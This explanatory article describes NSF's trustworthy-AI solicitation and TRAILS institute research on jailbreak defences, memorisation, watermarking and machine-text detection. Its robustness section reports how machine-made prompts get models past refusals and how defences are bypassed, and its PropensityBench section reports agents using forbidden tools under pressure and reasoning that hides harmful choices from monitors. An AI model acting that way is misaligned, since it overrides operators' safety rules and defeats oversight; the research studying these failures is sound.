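# Technical methods for trustworthy AI under NSF solicitation 22-502 and the TRAILS institute

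## What the NSF asked for and whom it funded

Trustworthy AI is the study of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people have good reason to rely on, and how to tell whether a given system deserves that reliance. The work is partly technical, such as making a program harder to fool, and partly social, such as finding out what people want from a program that helps decide whether they get a loan. In October 2021 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, offered up to $20 million for an institute on the subject. The award went to the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS), which is led by the University of Maryland and began its funded term in June 2023.

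Trustworthiness is a property of a system, while trust is the attitude of the people who use the system or are affected by it. Either can exist without the other. In the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law* (2023), the institute's director, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III, described people who "overtrust" AI by giving it tasks it cannot do, and people who "undertrust" it and so avoid systems that could help them. On this view, the aim is for trust to match trustworthiness, not just to increase, since good advertising can increase trust in a bad product.

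### The solicitation

On 8 October 2021, NSF posted solicitation 22-502, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), a public call for funding proposals. The new institutes would join a network of 18 existing AI institutes. NSF offered $140 million across six themes: cybersecurity, the neural and cognitive foundations of AI, agriculture and forestry, decision making, trustworthy AI, and education. It planned about seven awards, two for education and one for each of the other themes, at $16 million to $20 million each over four to five years. Full proposals were due on 13 May 2022, and NSF expected most of the winners to start on 1 June 2023.

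Other federal agencies and IBM shared the cost of particular themes. The partner for Theme 5, Trustworthy AI, was the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards.

Every institute, whatever its theme, had to combine foundational and use-inspired research. Foundational research aims to develop theory and methods that do not depend on any one application. Use-inspired research is done in a real domain, such as medicine or transport, and is supposed to produce new knowledge there rather than only apply known techniques to a new problem.

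### What Theme 5 required

NSF required every Theme 5 proposal to cover and integrate three dimensions: foundations of trust and trustworthiness, building trustworthy systems, and ethical and societal considerations.

Under foundations, NSF asked what makes an AI system trustworthy. It started with cars and electric lighting, which people trust because they are reliable and predictable, meet measurable standards, and can be fixed when they break. As AI systems grow more complex, NSF argued, the requirements "begin to resemble our requirements for trusting other humans." People want to know that a system will act in their interests, obey the law and respect their values. NSF wanted theory, formal frameworks and empirical studies to make sense of this much harder standard.

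The ethical and societal dimension concerns the people a system affects, who may belong to groups with very different beliefs, traditions and economic positions. NSF wanted designs that respect people's autonomy and account for unintended consequences. It considered this side of AI relatively underdeveloped and expected technologists to work on it with social scientists.

Most of the technical content sits under building trustworthy systems. Reliability and dependability, NSF wrote, do not suffice. Its text comes down to six requirements for a system:

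1. It should be transparent, accountable and explainable. NSF did not define these words. In ordinary use, transparency means that people can find out what a system is and how it works, accountability means that someone answers for what it does, and explainability means that a user can learn why it produced a particular output.
2. It should work under uncertainty, whether the cause is ambiguity, inconsistent information, or people and sources that do not deserve trust.
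3. It should estimate its own reliability in each situation and detect when a task lies beyond its competence. A diagnostic program that does well on adults and badly on infants, for example, should report less confidence when the patient is an infant.
4. It should withstand unexpected events, questionable decisions, data of unknown origin and data that someone designed to fool it. The usual name for this is robustness: how well a system keeps working as intended when inputs are unexpected or hostile.
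5. It should recover and adapt, which includes repair and reconfiguration, when operating requirements or constraints change.
6. It should tell users about its limits, and about the steps it takes to deal with them, in good time.

Some of these are much easier to test than others. A researcher can count how often hostile inputs succeed, or compare a system's stated confidence with how often it is right. Accountability can't be measured this way because it depends on institutions as well as software. NSF acknowledged this by adding conditions that go beyond the code itself: the expertise of the development team, broad involvement of people with a stake in the result, and sound procedures for testing and auditing.

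The theme names properties, such as robustness, but does not prescribe algorithms or set minimum scores. A team could pursue robustness with an input filter, a different training method or a mathematical proof. That freedom suits basic research, but it also means that nobody can grade the institute against the solicitation by comparing numbers with targets.

Fairness and privacy are missing from the solicitation's technical requirements. They appear only in a list of topics that researchers had already begun to advance, along with safety, transparency, explainability, accountability, accuracy and reliability. NSF welcomed more work on all of these but strongly encouraged proposers to pursue new lines of research.

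NSF also wanted the institute to play a major role in developing measures, benchmarks, testbeds and certification methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, a testbed is a controlled setting for trying them out, and certification is a procedure for vouching that a system meets a standard. NIST's interest was in this work. When NSF announced the award, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said in a statement from NIST (2023) that the ability to measure trustworthiness and its effects on people "is limited". NSF had said nearly the same thing in the solicitation nineteen months earlier.

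### The institute that won

NSF announced all seven institutes in May 2023, and TRAILS is the one for trustworthy AI. Its four academic partners are the University of Maryland, George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University. Other participants include the AI company Arthur AI, the research centre FinRegLab and the language museum Planet Word.

Award 2229885 funds the institute through a cooperative agreement, a type of grant in which the NSF stays involved in the work. The award runs from 1 June 2023 to an estimated end date of 31 May 2028, and the University of Maryland College of Information's project page, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, lists a total of $20 million. The government commits, or "obligates", the money in instalments. By 10 September 2025 it had obligated $17,190,049, about 86% of the total and up from $2,250,000 at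 the outset, according to *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)* on HigherGov, a website that compiles federal award data. The college's page gives a much lower, undated figure of $7,626,273 for money awarded so far. HigherGov lists the same amount against a single NSF budget account, so the lower figure is probably an older or partial total.

TRAILS divides its research into four thrusts, which it now calls "trails". TRAILS's *Research* describes them and names their leads:

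| Thrust | Lead | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory design | Katie Shilton, Maryland | Building AI with the people it will affect |
| Methods and metrics | Tom Goldstein, Maryland | New algorithms, and measures of how AI systems behave |
| Sense-making | David Broniatowski, George Washington | How people interpret AI systems, and when their trust is appropriate |
| Participatory governance | Susan Ariel Aaronson, George Washington | How policymakers can encourage trust, participation and accountability |

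Faculty and students at Morgan State, under Virginia Byrne, work across all four on projects about AI and education.

The thrusts correspond loosely to the three dimensions of Theme 5. Sense-making covers much of the question of what trust is, and participatory design and governance cover most of the ethical and societal work. The technical requirements fall mainly under methods and metrics. Goldstein works on machine learning and optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best solution among many. In its summary of the award, reproduced by HigherGov, NSF calls his thrust "technical design" and lists three tasks: developing algorithms that promote transparency and trust, building tools that make AI systems more robust, and finding ways to help users and developers understand how the systems operate. The summary does not mention recovery and adaptation, the fifth requirement in the list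 above.

The technical programme is one of four parts of TRAILS, which also studies public participation, psychology and policy. TRAILS has done research with NIST, and the two also co-hosted the first plenary meeting of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, according to TRAILS's *Partnerships*.

TRAILS also makes seed grants, small awards that get new projects started. It has awarded four rounds: eight grants worth just over $1.5 million in January 2024 (UMIACS, *TRAILS AI Institute Announces First Round of Seed Funding*, 2024); five worth $685,000 later that year (TRAILS); seven worth just over $750,000 in July 2025 (TRAILS, 2025); and five worth just over $515,000 in August 2026 (George Washington University, *TRAILS Awards Over $515K for Trustworthy AI Research*, 2026). One grant in the latest round went to Nan Wu and Peng Wei of George Washington University for a project on autonomous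 drones. They will try to make compact models that combine vision and language respond faster and more reliably when drones fly over cities, and will test the models in simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles.

### Language models, tokens and log-perplexity

NSF's examples of AI components were deep learning models, constraint satisfaction networks and planning, and Theme 5 does not mention language models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after the proposal deadline and before the award began. Much of the technical work by TRAILS researchers has since dealt with language models of this kind.

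A language model is a program that assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. To generate text, the model uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

The same probabilities can score text that already exists, whoever wrote it. The model goes through the text and, at each position, computes the probability of the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each one computed from the tokens before it,

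log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A higher value means that the model found the text more surprising. Suppose that each word in "The cat drank milk" is one token and that a model gives them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| cat | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| drank | 0.125 | 2.08 |
| milk | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 4.85, and dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 1.21. If "ink" replaces "milk" and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, its negative logarithm is 6.91. The sum then rises to 11.07 and the log-perplexity to 2.77, so one unlikely word more than doubles the score. We take an average because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every token, and without averaging, any long text would look more surprising than a short one. The score also depends on the model. A model trained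 on many texts about squid might give "ink" a higher probability.

Researchers use log-perplexity to look for hostile prompts that contain strings of gibberish, which tend to score high, and for machine-written text, which tends to score low.

### How a paper can belong to TRAILS

The institute's work has no clear boundary, because its researchers hold other grants, work with people elsewhere and had careers before 2023. Their papers are connected to TRAILS in three ways, which support different claims about what the award paid for.

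The strongest tie between a paper and the award is an acknowledgment that names award 2229885. Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, and some groups also list the papers an award supported. The University of Maryland page of Jordan Boyd-Graber's research group, for instance, lists five papers from 2025 and 2026 under a heading that credits the award, including one on what leads people to delegate questions to a computer partner. Even this evidence needs some caution, because an acknowledgment can list several funders without showing how much each contributed.

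Other papers are by TRAILS members but do not name the award. Readers can check authors against the member list TRAILS publishes, which includes lead investigators, faculty and postdoctoral researchers. These papers are evidence of what people at the institute work on, but only weak evidence of what the institute funded, since another grant may have paid for the whole project.

The remaining papers predate the institute. TRAILS's page for Goldstein lists work from as early as 2021, including a comparison of bias in face recognition by computers and by people, a study of image generators that copy their training pictures, and a method for watermarking the output of language models. The watermarking paper appeared in January 2023, about four months before the award began, so TRAILS cannot have paid for it, but it is part of the expertise Goldstein brought to the methods and metrics thrust.

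## Robustness and privacy: hostile prompts and memorised training data

Companies train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making counterfeit money. Attackers can use software to find text that gets a model to answer anyway. In September 2023, three months after the TRAILS award began, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested four defences against such machine-made prompts in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Goldstein, who heads the methods and metrics thrust, is a co-author. The September 2023 version has no acknowledgments, so it counts as work by TRAILS members that does not name the award.

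The team scored each defence by the attack success rate, the share of hostile prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A program counted an attack as a success if the reply contained no phrases from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "illegal". This test is crude because a nonsensical reply also counts as a success.

### Four defences from 2023

A perplexity filter is meant to catch the gibberish in machine-made hostile prompts by blocking any prompt whose log-perplexity is above a threshold. A windowed version scores the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and blocks it if any chunk scores too high, so a long stretch of normal text doesn't offset a short stretch of gibberish.

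Jain and colleagues set the thresholds at the highest scores in a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so all of those requests passed. The filter only detects strange text, so the model itself still has to refuse harmful requests in plain English. On five small models, the windowed filter stopped every machine-made prompt, and the simple filter missed 1% of them on one model.

The filters also flagged harmless instructions, 6.3% of them on average for the simple filter and 8.9% for the windowed one. Rates for individual models ranged from about 2.5% to 16%. The team thought that dropping one query in ten would be untenable, and suggested sending flagged prompts to a second defence instead of discarding them.

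Paraphrasing could be that second defence. Another model, in this case ChatGPT, rewrites the prompt before it reaches the target model. The rewrite usually keeps the meaning of the request but loses the unusual string of tokens that made the attack work. Retokenisation is a milder version that keeps the wording but splits tokens into smaller pieces, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". An attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens may then fail, while the model can still process normal text.

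The table gives attack success rates with and without these two defences. The last column shows how often each model answered the same harmful requests without an attack.

| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrasing | Attack, retokenisation | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Guanaco | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Alpaca | 0.96 | 0.88 | – | 0.95 |
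| Falcon | 0.70 | – | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Paraphrasing had little effect on Alpaca because the model answered 95% of the harmful requests even without an attack (last column). Paraphrasing can remove the effect of an attack, but it can't make a model refuse requests it never learned to refuse. With paraphrasing, Alpaca's rate fell slightly below 0.95 because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

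Both defences made the models less useful. Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. This may be partly because ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rephrasing it. Retokenisation lowered Vicuna's score on the same test from 54.4 to 47.6 and Guanaco's from 53.2 to 48.9. It also raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna answered without any attack from 6% to 11%, perhaps because Vicuna's safety training had only covered text in its usual tokens.

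Adversarial training is the fourth defence and the standard one for image classifiers. Developers create attacks during training and teach the model to handle them. This required too much computation for language models, because generating a single hostile prompt could take hours on several processors. The team instead mixed prompts written by human testers into the training data of a small model, with refusals as the correct answers. This barely changed the attack success rate, which was 96% without the training and 95% to 96% with it. A harsher variant also trained the model away from the harmful answers, and the model ended up repeating the same token. The team did not test training on machine-made attacks, so the results provide little evidence about whether that would work.

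### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

None of these defences is secure against someone who knows exactly how it works. Jain and colleagues showed, for example, that an attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model can get a hostile prompt through the paraphrasing intact. They nevertheless argued that such defences can be worth having, and that researchers should judge them by how much computing they force an attacker to do.

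They argue that computing power is the constraint on attacks against chatbots. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers usually limit how much the attacker may change the picture, since the danger is a change that people can't see. Nobody inspects most prompts to a chatbot, so a similar limit would serve little purpose. The attack in these experiments used 513,000 model evaluations, and the team estimated that attacks on language models take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in vision. A defence that requires attackers to use even more could make attacks impractical for many people, particularly if the company keeps the details of the defence secret.

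The team found some evidence for this by simulating an attacker who tried to keep log-perplexity low, which made the attack much weaker. One of the better versions succeeded 52% of the time against an undefended model, but only 32% of its prompts passed the windowed filter.

The history of computer vision gives good reason to doubt simple defences against hostile text. Researchers proposed many detectors and filters for hostile images, and others broke the detectors even when their inner workings were secret. A theoretical result also implies that building a strong detector should be about as hard as building a robust classifier. The text defences may have looked good in 2023 only because the attacks were new and clumsy. The team accepted this possibility, writing that the weakness of text attacks "may rapidly change in the future" or may not.

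Attack success rates for newer models suggest that the doubts were reasonable. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, describes tests with an attacking language model that could adapt over a conversation. The attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 44.6% against Meta's own Muse Spark and 81.7% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests measured whole models, so they don't show how well a perplexity filter or a paraphraser would work on its own. But a language model can attack in fluent sentences, and a filter for gibberish would probably let most of those through. The argument that attacks take too many resources holds only if the attacker has no method that needs fewer.

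Robustness also varied a lot by subject. On requests for help with cyberattacks, Muse Spark did best of the four models, with attackers succeeding 9.0% of the time, compared with 31.7% to 59.0% for the others. It did worst on AgentDojo, a test that hides hostile text in material an AI agent reads while working. Attacks there succeeded 11.7% of the time, compared with 3.0% or less for the other three. The models also still wrongly refuse some requests. Meta reports wrongful refusal rates on the OR-Bench benchmark of about 8% for Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 and 2% for the other two.

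Two TRAILS members, Soheil Feizi and Furong Huang of the University of Maryland, want firmer guarantees. With Andrew Wilson of New York University they hold a $1.8 million award from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop benchmarks for robust and accurate language models. According to TRAILS, the project covers three problems:

- Consistency: a model should give stable answers when a user words the same question slightly differently. The team plans to use smoothing, a mathematical technique that evens out small variations.
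- Generalisation: the researchers want to know how well a model handles tasks that its training did not cover, and whether size, architecture or training method makes the difference.
- Hostile prompts: they will model a conversation as a series of decisions and use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to keep the system to its intended goals.

Feizi describes the aim as a "certifiable safety net". A certificate would go further than the 2023 study, which left open whether anyone could prove that an attack requires some minimum amount of computation.

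### Models under operational pressure

A model can also do harm when nobody is trying to fool it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents break explicit safety rules when a task is going badly. Huang co-led the work, and TRAILS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* lists her as core faculty. The paper acknowledges support from DARPA, the Air Force, private donors and a different NSF award, but does not mention award 2229885.

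Each test gives a model a job and a set of simulated tools. One tool does the job safely. Another does it dangerously, and the instructions forbid using that tool and describe the harm it would cause. The model learns that both tools would finish the job. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message that reports a fault in the underlying software. The model can keep trying, stop, or use the forbidden tool.

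The model is then sent twelve messages that put increasing pressure on it, with senders rising in rank from automated systems to senior executives. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: shortage of time, financial loss, shortage of resources, threats to replace the model, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is checking. The model gets up to twelve turns after each message. The run ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

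The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which means an AI system copying itself or gathering resources without permission. Each scenario is tested under six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tests. A model's propensity score is the percentage of tests in which it uses the forbidden tool at any point, with the four areas weighted equally. Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models. The table shows seven of them and the average for all twelve.

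| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

The last column is the most worrying. In one scenario, the researchers changed the forbidden tool's name from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still warned against it by name. Changes like this nearly quadrupled o4-mini's score. Some models seem to avoid dangerous-sounding words more reliably than dangerous actions.

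Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the results, because the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time when the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. General ability also made little difference, as the correlation between a model's propensity score and its rating on a popular leaderboard was only about 0.10.

The averages don't isolate the effect of pressure, because a run with pressure can have thirteen rounds, while a run without it has one. The extra rounds give the model many more chances to break the rule, which could explain some of the rise from 18.6% to 46.9%. Runs with twelve neutral reminders would help to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of extra rounds. The test is also harsher than most real jobs because its safe tool always fails, while the permitted method in a real job usually works. The scores are best used to compare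 models in a bad situation, and they don't predict how often an agent will misbehave at work.

Meta included the benchmark in its safety report on Muse Spark, which scored 24.5%. TRAILS credits Meta's scientists with the testing, but Meta writes that Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, ran it. The newest models with published scores were GPT-5.2, at 34.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 52.9%, but Scale AI had not tested the three rival models in Meta's report. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* therefore overstates the result when it describes Muse Spark's score as lower than those of current state-of-the-art models. Two older models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored well below 24.5% in the original paper, at least when the forbidden tool had an alarming name.

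Meta also compared Muse Spark's written reasoning with its actions. The model's stated plans matched its actions only 55% of the time, and a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed 25% of the harmful choices. Anyone supervising such an agent would benefit from watching its actions too.

### How models memorise

Models also pose a privacy risk because they can memorise training data, meaning that they can reproduce passages or images from it. If the data includes someone's address or a copyrighted novel, a user may be able to extract it. A company that uses the output could then infringe copyright without knowing it, and the law on distributing a model that can reproduce copyrighted work is unsettled.

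Image generators also copy their training data. Gowthami Somepalli, Goldstein and colleagues studied this in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, which predates the institute. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) cites that paper as evidence that a generator can reproduce training data even when the user doesn't know what the data contains. Somepalli and Goldstein also co-wrote the goldfish paper, which names award 2229885 in its acknowledgments.

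Developers could already reduce memorisation by deleting duplicates from the training data, but the web is full of near-copies that are hard to find. They could also use differential privacy, a training method which guarantees that no single item has much effect on the model, but this takes a lot of computation and can make the model worse. Hans and colleagues looked for a method that needs less computation.

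### The goldfish loss

Training adjusts a language model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the tokens of a text. The standard loss is the log-perplexity of the training text. If training repeats a passage often enough, the model can bring its loss on that passage close to zero by memorising it.

The goldfish loss leaves some of the tokens out of the average:

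goldfish loss = −(sum of ln *p* over the tokens that count) / (number of tokens that count)

With the probabilities from the earlier example, the negative logarithms for "The cat drank milk" are 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69. If "milk" doesn't count, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or 1.39. The model still reads "milk" when it predicts whatever comes next, but training doesn't reward it for predicting "milk" at that point, so it doesn't learn to.

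When the model later generates the passage, it can reproduce the text until it reaches a token that didn't count in training. It must then predict that token from general patterns of language, and it may well produce a different word. The words that follow depend on that wrong word, so the text tends to drift away from the original.

A model that has to guess some of the tokens in a long passage is unlikely to recite it perfectly, even if each guess is probably right, because the probabilities multiply. If a model has memorised a text well enough to get each token right with probability 0.999, it will recite 256 tokens perfectly with probability 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%. If a third of the tokens didn't count towards the training loss and the model guesses each of those correctly with probability 0.95, that chance falls to about 1%. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98% to 75%.

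The same tokens must count every time a passage appears. If the program picked new ones at random each time, every token would eventually count and the model could learn the whole text. Hans and colleagues therefore feed the preceding 13 tokens into a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. If the number is low enough, the next token doesn't count. A news story that appears on fifty websites with different headers then has the same gaps on nearly all of them. Using fewer preceding tokens would interfere with learning common phrases. With seven, for instance, a model might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power" with "Power".

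In the first experiment, an extreme test, the team trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on the same 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the standard loss, but none with the goldfish loss set to leave out one token in four. The goldfish-trained model still picked up fragments, and the word sequences it shared with the originals were about twice as long as those from a model that had never seen the articles.

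A more realistic experiment trained a model of 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. When the loss left out one token in three or four, the model's overlap with those passages was mostly the same as for a model that had never seen them. The experiment also supported the explanation, since with one token in four left out, 81% of recitations first went wrong exactly at a token the loss had left out.

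Training is slower, because a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens for 20 billion to count toward the loss. Once the team allowed for this, the two losses produced about equally good models, with no systematic difference in scores on standard benchmarks.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports a separate test on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with only 2% of tokens left out. After 128 exposures to a text, the standard 8-billion-parameter model reproduced most test passages almost perfectly, scoring above 0.95 on an overlap measure where 1 is an exact copy. The goldfish models stayed below 0.4. This is good evidence that the method works outside the original laboratory, but weaker evidence about the largest models, which tend to memorise more.

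The goldfish loss comes with no guarantee, and it does much less to hide whether a text was in the training data. In one test, attackers tried to tell from a model's scores whether it had trained on a given document. With a simple method and a false positive rate of 0.1%, they could identify over 95% of the training documents for a standard model and fewer than 10% for the strongest goldfish models. With a sharper method, they still identified well over 60% for those goldfish models. Attackers who searched through many possible continuations also recovered more text when the loss left out fewer tokens. If the training data contains near-copies of a text and the loss leaves out different tokens in each, one copy could reveal what another hides.

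The method is also weaker at protecting short secrets, such as door codes, than long passages, such as a chapter of a novel. If one token in four is excluded from the training loss, a three-token string has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of containing no excluded tokens.

### Removing data after training

The goldfish loss can't remove what a model has already memorised. If a person asks a company to delete their data, the surest way to comply is to retrain the model without it, which can cost millions of dollars, according to TRAILS's *UMD Team Develops Precise "Undo Button" for AI Memory*. Unlearning methods try to get the same result by editing the finished model. Hans and colleagues considered these methods useful only for last-minute touch-ups and preferred to prevent memorisation during training.

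Feizi led a team from Maryland and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems that developed an unlearning method called Model State Arithmetic and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2026. The method relies on checkpoints, copies of the model saved at various stages of training. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise 'Undo Button' for AI Memory*, it can erase selected information while preserving the model's overall intelligence and reasoning skills. Because it needs checkpoints, it is mainly useful to the developers who trained the model. A company that downloads only the finished version would have to ask them for the earlier copies.

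## Transparency: identifying machine-written text

Transparency, one of the first things NSF asked for, includes being able to tell whether a machine wrote a text. By August 2026, about 24% of public web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026). Before 2022, the share was close to zero.

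There are two main ways to identify machine-written text. The company that runs a model can put a hidden signal in the text as the model generates it, or someone else can look for statistical traces afterwards. Goldstein and his co-authors at Maryland have developed a method of each kind.

### The green-list watermark

A watermark is a statistical signal in generated text that readers do not notice and a program can detect. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described one in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, which predates the award. The watermark changes how a model picks each token:

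1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as it would without a watermark.
2. A hash function, as in the goldfish loss, turns the previous token into a number, and a random number generator starts from that number.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, which are always the same after the same token.
4. The program adds a fixed bias to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token.

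The conversion is exponential, so a bias of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the probability of the green word rises from 50% to 88%. If the red word starts at 99.9%, its probability falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore mostly affects choices where several words would be suitable, which is why it does little harm to the text.

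Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. A person who writes without knowing the lists will still use some green tokens by chance. The test measures how far the count is above that level, in standard deviations:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and g is the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and 140 of the tokens are green. Chance alone would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. So z is 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. A z of 5.7 should occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts.

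The team tested these settings, with a bias of 2, on about 500 texts of 200 tokens from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of the texts.

Most of the misses were texts with low entropy, meaning that the next token was easy to predict. After "Barack", the next token is almost certain to be "Obama", whether a person or a machine is writing. Computer code and text that the model has memorised contain many such passages. An earlier, stricter version of the watermark banned red tokens completely. It could mark a text as short as 16 tokens, but it might have stopped the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

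Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens in a watermarked text, and the bound rises with the entropy of the model's predictions. With half the vocabulary green and a bias of 2, the bound is 0.88 × T × S, where T is the number of tokens in the text and S is the average "spike entropy" of the predictions. The spike entropy of one prediction is the sum of p / (1 + 0.76p) over all tokens, where p is each token's probability. It is close to 1 when many tokens are about equally likely, and 0.57 when one token is certain. For a text of 200 tokens, the bound therefore ranges from 100 green tokens, the number expected in unmarked text, to about 176. The test texts had an average S of 0.807, which gives a bound of 142.

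The false positive rate of three in 100,000 also depends on the assumption that the z-scores of unmarked text follow a normal curve. Repeated phrases can make this assumption false. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human biography that repeats the name may collect too many green tokens, so the team recommended counting each repeated phrase only once. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), which proposes a faster way to draw the green list, tested the assumption on 4,000 unmarked texts from a language model. The scores departed from the normal curve, with a gap of up to 0.068 between the predicted and actual cumulative shares, though the watermarked texts still stood out clearly. But anyone who plans to accuse people based on a z-score should first measure the false positive rate on real human writing.

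A bigger limitation is that the method depends on whoever runs the model to add the bias. The test can't detect text from a model that doesn't use the watermark.

### Binoculars

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) developed Binoculars, a detector that works without the model owner's help and needs no training on examples of machine-written text. Goldstein is a co-author of the paper, *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, and its acknowledgments list award 2229885 and several other sources of funding.

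A simpler detector could use log-perplexity alone, which tends to be low for machine-written text, but the detector has no access to the prompt. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The reply fits the request but will seem odd to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. Its log-perplexity was 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so the simpler detector would classify it as human-written.

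Binoculars corrects for this by estimating how surprising a machine's own choice of words would be at the same points in the text. It uses two related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. At each position, Falcon-7B gives every possible next token *v* a probability *q*(*v*), and Falcon-7B-Instruct gives it a probability *p*(*v*). Then

log cross-perplexity = the average over all positions of −Σ *q*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

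Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

where Falcon-7B-Instruct also supplies the log-perplexity. Suppose that only three words could follow "The cat drank":

| Next word | Falcon-7B, *q* | Falcon-7B-Instruct, *p* | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| water | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| ink | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The log cross-perplexity at this position is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.92. The ratio is 0.69 / 0.92, or 0.75, if the text continues with "milk", and 2.5 if it continues with "ink". For a whole text, Binoculars averages each quantity over all positions before dividing. A low score means the words are about as predictable as a machine's would be, or more so, and the detector flags any text that scores below 0.901.

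The capybara passage scored 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The passage was surprising, but a language model's predictions at the same points would have been more surprising. Binoculars correctly flagged the passage as machine-written.

Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts in tests on news stories, creative writing and student essays, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Hans and colleagues chose such a low rate because they considered false accusations the most worrying harm. If a million students wrote their own essays, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag 100 of them, while one with a rate of 1% would flag 10,000. If there were also 10,000 machine-written essays and either detector caught 9,000 of them, about 99% of the essays flagged at the lower rate would be machine-written, compared with fewer than half at the higher rate.

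An outside test gives some support for the low false-positive rate. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) reports that Binoculars correctly classified 99.96% of about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017, before the first GPT models. It wrongly flagged about seven articles, a rate four times that of the original tests but still low.

### Non-native writers, other languages and famous texts

Writers who are learning English may use simpler and more predictable wording, which a detector could mistake for a machine's. Hans and colleagues cite an earlier study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. They tested Binoculars on essays from a website where English learners get help with their writing, using both the originals and versions with corrected grammar. Its accuracy was 99.67% on both.

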